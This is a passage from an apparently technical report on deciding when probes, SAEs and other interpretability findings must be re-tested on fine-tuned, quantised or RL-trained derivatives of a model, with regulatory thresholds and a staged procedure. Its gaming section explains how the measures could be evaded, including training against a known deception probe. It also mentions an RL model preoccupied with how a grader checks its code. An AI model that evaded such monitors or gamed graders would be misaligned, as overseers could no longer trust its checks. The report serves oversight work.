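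The results also depend on how common failure is. In Duan's tests, about 1.9% of probes failed on quantised models and 43% on LoRA models. Suppose the same cut-off caught 90% of failures and cleared 90% of working probes in both groups. On quantised models, 85% of its flags would be false alarms, and only 0.2% of the probes it cleared would fail. On LoRA models, 13% of the flags would be false alarms, but 7.8% of the cleared probes would fail. Someone who validated the cut-off mainly on quantised models would therefore greatly underestimate the risk of relying on it for fine-tuned ones.

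## Setting a cut-off for re-examining a derivative

Regulators and developers already use cut-offs for modified models. The main ones are mostly based on how much computation the modification took, which a company can estimate before training starts. They do not refer to weights, activations or latents.

### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose model, normally the company that developed it and put it on the European market. Providers must document their models, except some released as open source. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them and reduce the risks. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may become the provider of the new version, but the Act does not specify when. The European Commission (2025) addressed this in its *Guidelines on the scope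 of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider, according to these guidelines, only if its modification leads to a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". As an indication of such a change, the Commission looks at training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The modification must have used more than a third of the original model's:

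$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

For a model trained with $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, the cut-off is $10^{25}$. A fine-tune that takes $10^{20}$ operations is 100,000 times below the cut-off, regardless of its effect on the model. That is enough to train a 400-billion-parameter model on about 40 million tokens, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Wang and colleagues needed only a few thousand examples of bad advice to make GPT-4o give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

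Modifiers who can neither find out nor estimate the original model's compute use a third of one of the Commission's general thresholds instead. This gives a cut-off of $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations if the original model has systemic risk and $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ if it does not. In the example, the cut-off would be a third as high for a modifier who did not know the original figure.

The Commission set the threshold relative to the original model's training compute because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the parameters cancel out for ordinary training, and a modification crosses the threshold if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original training did. That ratio has little to do with what the model learned from those tokens.

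The European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*. Cursor's Composer 2 may be one. If its base model accounted for a quarter of the total computation, as the Cursor executive said, the modification used three times the original compute, which is nine times the one-third threshold.

An earlier draft set a fixed threshold of about $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The final threshold for the model in the example is about 3,000 times higher, so the draft would have covered far more modifications. The draft also covered the original developer's own modifications (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*), whereas the final rule covers only those made by other companies (Orrick, *EU Commission*,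 2025).

The rule appears not to have changed in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarizes the Digital Omnibus, the law that amended the Act in July, and mentions no change to the rule. However, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to review its compute thresholds, and new thresholds would also change the fallback values. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

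A model legally remains the same model however much its original developer trains it after pretraining, because the European Commission finds it currently hard to define a good boundary between relevant and irrelevant modifications. Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version would therefore count as one model, although the base model's refusal direction hardly works in the tuned version. Developers of models with systemic risk must instead assess the risks continuously, without waiting for a cut-off.

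The Commission designed the rule to assign legal duties, not to show whether interpretability tools still work. Using it as a cut-off for re-examination would exempt nearly every adapter and every quantised model. Yet in Duan's tests, probes often failed on fine-tuned models that would almost certainly fall far below its threshold.

### Other triggers based on compute and time

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest models, covers a model if its original training and any later fine-tuning or RL together took more than $10^{26}$ operations. A fine-tune of $10^{20}$ operations adds only a millionth to a total of that size, so the total shows whether a model is large, but not whether a modification changed it. The law also requires developers to publish a new transparency report when they deploy a substantially modified version of a covered model, but sets no numerical threshold for "substantially".

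Developers have used compute and time to decide when their models need new safety evaluations. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better training methods, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's framework of the same year aimed to evaluate models after a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised these documents. A time limit catches many small changes that add up, but it can leave one harmful fine-tune unexamined for months.

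### Measuring the change in capabilities instead

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, looked for a criterion closer to what a modification does. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, though it does not represent the Commission's position. Their preferred measure is the distance between two *capability profiles*. A profile lists a model's level in each of four broad cognitive domains, estimated from how difficult a task the model can handle. For an original profile $C_o$ and an altered profile $C_a$, the distance is the sum of the absolute differences, known as the L1 distance:

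$$d_1(C_o, C_a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert C_{o,i} - C_{a,i} \rvert$$

The cut-off uses L1 distance because it adds up over successive modifications. Suppose one fine-tune raises a model's first capability by one level and a later fine-tune raises its second by one level. The L1 distance from the original is 1 after the first step and 2 after the second. The straight-line distance would be only 1.41 after both, and a distance based on the largest change in any one capability would stay at 1. Splitting a large modification into small ones therefore does not reduce the L1 distance, provided that evaluators always compare with the original model. Changes that reverse each other still cancel.

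Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider measuring agreement on individual benchmark questions, for which they suggest CAPA. This is more sensitive to narrow changes than comparing capability profiles, but it depends more on the choice of benchmark. They prefer capability profiles because general-purpose models handle many kinds of task, and because regulators could reuse the same tests to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

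This preference makes sense for their legal question but makes less sense for interpretability. They acknowledge that a model's capabilities can stay the same while its propensities, and so its risks, change. A model that has learned to give malicious advice may score the same as before in all four domains. They leave profiling propensities to future work.

Since testing every derivative takes effort, they also list proxies for behavioural change: the modification's monetary cost, compute, amount and variety of data, and strength. For fine-tuning, strength includes the size of the weight update and the number of weights changed. Only strength, such as the number of bits, applies to quantisation. They warn that no proxy has a fixed relation to behaviour, because some training methods achieve more with the same compute and because removing a skill is much easier than adding one.

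They therefore propose a protocol for validating proxies, one modification method at a time:

1. Choose the metrics that describe the modification, such as the number of bits for quantisation.
2. Design experiments that vary these metrics systematically.
3. Run the experiments on several models.
4. Measure how far each modified model's capability profile has moved.
5. If the metrics predict that movement well enough, convert the limit on capability change into a limit on the metrics.

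For example, researchers could quantise GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits and compare the capability profiles. The study reports no such experiments. Interpretability researchers could use the same protocol but replace the capability profile in step 4 with the result of a transfer test.

Pacchiardi and colleagues decline to name a threshold, calling it mostly a policy choice that should draw on data about how many modified models each value would affect. A cut-off for probe transfer is only partly a policy choice, because how often a probe fails at a given distance can be measured. The failure rate people should accept depends on what they use the probe for.

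### A change can matter without touching the tool

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 report by the Brussels think tank CERRE, examines a different threshold in the Act. This threshold applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants. These systems need a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose.

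The report recommends general criteria, supported by lists of changes that do and do not count. One criterion is whether a change significantly affects properties such as bias, robustness or interpretability. The report accepts numerical thresholds where feasible but warns against rigid criteria that soon become outdated. It also suggests periodically checking whether many small updates together amount to a substantial change, though it notes that this would add to companies' workload.

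One of its examples closely resembles a probe applied to a derivative. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' surgical risk and another to warn when they deteriorate after surgery. The warning system sets its alarm threshold according to the estimated risk. The supplier of the risk system then updates it, making it more accurate. The warning system may now work less well because its inputs have shifted, even though nobody has changed it. Similarly, improving a model can cause a monitor's old threshold to produce more false alarms.

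CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually lack an initial assessment to compare a change against. A transfer test needs one too, because without a record of how well a probe worked on the base model, nobody can tell whether the modification caused a poor result on the derivative.

### The case for a single cut-off

A company can work out how a compute rule applies to it before it spends anything on training, and a regulator can check the answer against technical records. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg call compute thresholds crude but argue that the alternatives are too. They consider the thresholds usable as long as regulators can depart from them when the result is clearly wrong.

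A numerical cut-off may also prompt examinations that would otherwise not happen. A company with 50 derivatives and no rule might test none of them, whereas even a mediocre cut-off would make it test a few. But derivatives below the cut-off may then get less attention than before, because the company can say they passed. That is acceptable if the cut-off only decides who must fill in documentation, but much less so if someone stops checking whether a monitor for dangerous requests still works.

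### Why one number fails for transfer

A cut-off on total change misses narrow modifications. Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. They propose combining a compute threshold with *consequence scanning*, a structured review of the risks that a modification could create or increase. The review would catch the hate-speech model if the reviewers thought of the risk or the organisation was honest about its training data.

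The right cut-off also depends on the finding, as the truthfulness and refusal directions in Llama showed. With four kinds of finding and five kinds of modification, setting a separate cut-off for each combination would require 20 cut-offs. Validating each one takes at least 29 observed failures, so all 20 would need at least 580. Researchers would also have to repeat much of this work as training methods changed.

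### Gaming a published cut-off

Developers who know the cut-off can train their models to stay below it. Hacker and Holweg expect companies to arrange their roles and contracts so that they do not count as providers, and even advise them to. If a compute rule applied to each round of training separately, a company could train a model in three rounds, each using 30% of the original compute, and reach 90% in total without crossing the one-third line in any round. Measuring from the original model, as the L1 distance does, or checking periodically, as CERRE suggests, would close this gap.

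Mechanistic measures can also understate how much a derivative has changed. A penalty during training can keep CKA near 1 while the model learns a new task. A developer can lower KL divergence by training the derivative to match the base model on ordinary text, while letting its answers to a few unusual prompts change. Mixing unrelated documents into the training data weakens the constant shift that ADL detects. Some of this happens without intent to deceive, since many developers already penalise KL divergence during RL to keep training stable.

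Evaluators can make gaming harder by keeping their test text secret and using several measures at once. They can also directly measure what they care about. If a developer trains a derivative so that the base model's SAE still reconstructs its activations and the SAE's latents still have the expected effects, the result is useful even if the developer only wanted to pass. But developers can game direct tests too. A developer who trained against a known deception probe might produce a model that deceives in ways the probe does not detect. Evaluators should therefore test with labelled examples that are new to the developer.

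### A staged procedure

It is more defensible to treat a large distance as a reason to re-examine a derivative, but never to treat a small distance as a reason to skip re-examination. The following procedure combines tests that researchers have used separately, and nobody has validated the combination.

1. **Screen the derivative.** Confirm which model it came from, then measure the relative weight change and the largest singular value of the update in each matrix. Compare activations and outputs on general text, on text from the derivative's own field and on prompts chosen for particular risks. Note the compute as well, if the developer discloses it. A large value on any measure calls for a fuller examination. Small values on all of them do not remove the need for the next stage.
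2. **Test every finding that someone relies on.** For an SAE, compare its reconstruction and added loss on the two models, then switch off the latents that matter. Test a direction by its effect on behaviour and a circuit by its faithfulness. For a probe, use new labelled examples and check its error rates at the threshold in use.
3. **Read what changed.** Apply Diff Mining or ADL, have a language model compare the two models' answers, and follow up anything unexpected with more prompts. If this reveals a new behaviour, add examples of it to the tests in stage 2.
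4. **Repair or replace what failed.** Start with the smallest repair, such as a new threshold for a probe or a short period of further training for an SAE. Then repeat the test on data that played no part in the repair. If it still fails, stop relying on the finding until someone has studied the derivative itself.

Stage 2 still needs numerical limits, but they apply to the tool's performance rather than the derivative's distance from the foundation model. A company can decide what share of dangerous requests its monitor may miss, because it can estimate the consequences. It has no similar basis for deciding that a CKA of 0.97 is too low.

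The limits also determine how much data the tests need. With 200 harmful and 200 harmless examples, a ROC-AUC of 0.90 has a margin of error of about 0.03. This sample is just large enough to detect a drop of 0.05, the size that Duan counted as a failure. Showing that a monitor raises false alarms on fewer than one in 1,000 harmless answers would take about 3,000 harmless answers with no false alarms.

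Stage 2 is only for people who apply a base-model finding to a particular derivative, so nobody needs to run the procedure on every public derivative. Stage 2 takes little computation for SAEs and probes, so the screen is more useful for deciding where to spend time on circuits, stage 3 and findings without a quick test.

### Two hypothetical derivatives

Suppose a company runs two derivatives, each made from an instruction-tuned model. For both, it relies on an SAE and on a probe that scores every token of an answer for signs of harmful advice. The probe raises an alarm if any token's score exceeds a threshold.

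The first derivative is a small adapter for an 8-billion-parameter base model, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The company trained the adapter on 5,000 examples of financial advice, about 6 million tokens over three passes. The second is a 32-billion-parameter model that has been through a long RL run on mathematics and programming. Its original training took $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations and the RL run took $1.5 \times 10^{24}$, including generating the practice answers. The test results in the table are invented but plausible.

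| | Small adapter | Long RL run |
|---|---|---|
| Compute relative to the one-third line | 800,000 times below | 1.3 times above |
| Relative weight change | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| KL divergence on general text | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| SAE's added loss on general text, base model and derivative | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.16 |
| Probe's ROC-AUC per token, base model and derivative | 0.95, 0.94 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| Harmless answers that set off an alarm, base model and derivative | 2%, 6% | 2%, 86% |

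The compute rule separates the two derivatives sharply, while the weight change and KL divergence are small for both. A company that used only a weight or output cut-off here would probably not re-examine either one.

For the adapter, the probe still ranks tokens well, but its scores have shifted and it raises three times as many false alarms. A new threshold fixes this. In stage 3, Diff Mining lists words such as "guaranteed" and "double", so the evaluators ask the model for advice on investments and then on unrelated subjects. The model sometimes recommends reckless medical treatments, and the probe catches only half of these answers. The original test missed the problem because it contained no similar examples. The evaluators add the new answers to the probe's training data and test it on others it has not seen. They also look for the cause, for example by checking whether a latent like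 the "toxic persona" in GPT-4o has become more active. If they cannot make the monitor reliable, the company can stop using the adapter and keep the original model.

For the RL model, the probe itself has not become worse. The model's answers have grown from about 200 tokens to 20,000, because it now reasons at length before it replies. If the probe wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000, and its errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a false alarm rises from

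$$1 - 0.9999^{200} \approx 2\% \qquad \text{to} \qquad 1 - 0.9999^{20{,}000} \approx 86\%$$

Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the evaluators might also miss more harmful answers. Instead, they try averaging the scores over passages and check both error rates on labelled answers of the new length.

In the same test on long reasoning texts, the SAE adds 0.35 to the derivative's loss and 0.33 to the base model's. The SAE was therefore already poor on such text, and RL made it only slightly worse. It needs further training on reasoning texts before anyone uses it to study how the derivative solves problems.

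In stage 3, the evaluators notice that the RL model often writes about how a grader will check its code, which the base model rarely did. No finding about the base model covers this behaviour, so they must study it in the derivative. If the company continues the RL run, the evaluators repeat the tests on the new version and compare the results with those of both the base model and the previous version, so that small losses cannot add up unnoticed.
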